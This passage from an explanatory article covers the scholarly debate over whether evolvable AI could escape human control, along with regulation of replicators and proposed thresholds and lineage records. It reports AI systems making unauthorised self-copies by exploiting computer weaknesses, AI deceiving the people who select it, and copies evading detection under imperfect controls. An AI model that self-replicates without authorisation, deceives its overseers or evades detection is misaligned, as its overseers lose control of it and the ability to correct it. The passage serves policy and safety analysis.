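| US change control plans | Already in use | Authorised changes need no new application | No specific rule |

The general rules would still apply to a replicator sold in Europe, and a safety assessment would have to consider the hazards of copying. But a manufacturer could define copying as part of the machine's task, and the Machinery Regulation sets no maximum number of copies.

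Product laws of this kind do not govern machines built and used on the Moon. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are responsible for what their companies do there, and must authorise and continually supervise it. That duty continues after a machine leaves the factory, so in principle it suits machines that change, but the treaty does not specify how a government should supervise a million of them.

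### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026, the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry started a debate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about whether AI software might evolve out of human control. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

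They distinguish *breeder* conditions, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* conditions, where selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They warn that under ecosystem conditions, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.

A breeder decides which variants to copy and can be held responsible for that choice, whereas in an ecosystem nobody makes it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want rules that restrict replication, treat variants of AI models as genetic material and make deception a disadvantage. According to a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend centralised and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

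Some researchers expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, since it could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from other bacteria. A language model could similarly work out which functions it needs in order to replicate, then find code that provides them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is further away. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich compared AI development to the domestication of animals. They argue in the abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. People can select AI systems for obedience, so competition need not make the systems selfish. But Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went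 feral" and reproduced without supervision.

Researchers disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a program that writes code from an archive, has a language model produce a new version and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards ecosystem conditions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests, which largely determine which programs have offspring. In that sense the system is still under breeder conditions, even though no person writes the new versions.

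### Who is doing the breeding?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for obedience, while its users select for entertainment, evasion of filters or skill in cyberattacks. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He argues that varied preferences may make it less likely that all AI systems develop the same dangerous traits. He adds that if criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

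Boudry's answer works well for the criminals, since a court could hold them responsible. It is less helpful when many people each make a small, innocent choice. If a million users each keep the version of a program that holds their attention longest, they may together select for manipulative programs, although none of them wanted to.

The two sides also disagree about what domestication can teach us about AI. Breeders usually select for traits such as fur or milk, which have little effect on whether people can control the animals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect people to select AI for greater cognitive ability, which could reduce the advantage that lets humans stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are weak evidence about AI agents that write code and operate computers, because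 those agents have many more ways to avoid control than a program that can only choose moves on a board.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this carries some risk but says that breeders chose dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. Mistakes can spread faster in software, because a developer can copy a faulty program millions of times in a day, while a hidden defect in one dog can reach only its descendants.

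Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, which is full of lies, and they gain nothing from a successful lie because it does not help them reproduce. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people and could help AI systems gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. For safety, whether a system can mislead the people who decide which systems to keep matters more than whether it has selfish motives.

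Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but it removes one obstacle to an ecosystem. The copies would still have to survive without human help, pass on variations and compete over many generations.

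### What if AI did go feral?

Both sides think that evolving AI would be hard to eradicate once it was reproducing freely. Boudry quotes a warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that imperfect controls favour whatever can evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose ten of a million copies of a program can often avoid detection. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and five evasive ones. The evasive share has risen from 0.001% to about 0.5%. If the population grows back in the same proportions, a second clean-up raises that share to about 71%.

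Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. Computer viruses have not destroyed the world's computers, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks that obedient AI could help hunt down feral AI. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because a capable AI agent might study the defences against it and redesign itself, which ordinary computer viruses cannot do.

Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should not wait for certainty. They appeal to the *precautionary principle* in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to overlook what is lost by doing without a technology. He argues, for example, that opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. But he accepts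 that a narrower principle may make sense when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

The objection is strongest against broad restrictions, such as limits on who may copy or modify any AI model, because these would also prevent useful work. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Boudry supports that ban. The two sides therefore agree on the rule that most directly concerns replicators, but disagree about how near the danger is.

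### Deciding when a system can evolve

A ban or a licence needs a test for which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until regulators can measure it. They propose checking an AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
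- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something introduces variation, such as retraining, merging models or rewriting code.
- Some variants do better than others, for example because they earn more money or evade detection.
- It has access to the outside world, through a browser, cloud computers or robots.

Most of these questions could also be asked about physical replicators. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine would copy itself, pass on its description and act on its surroundings, so its designers rely on error correction to limit variation. A robot in Eiben's reproduction centre has inherited variation and faces selection, but cannot copy itself without the centre.

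Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact AI agents to keep *lineage records* of changes to instructions, memories, tools and models. They would also set firm limits on release. For example, agents could not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?", whereas existing rules are mostly based on a product's intended use and abilities.

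Lineage records would also help assign responsibility. If a person made a harmful change, the records could identify that person. If the system changed itself, they could show which version it started from and who approved that version's release.
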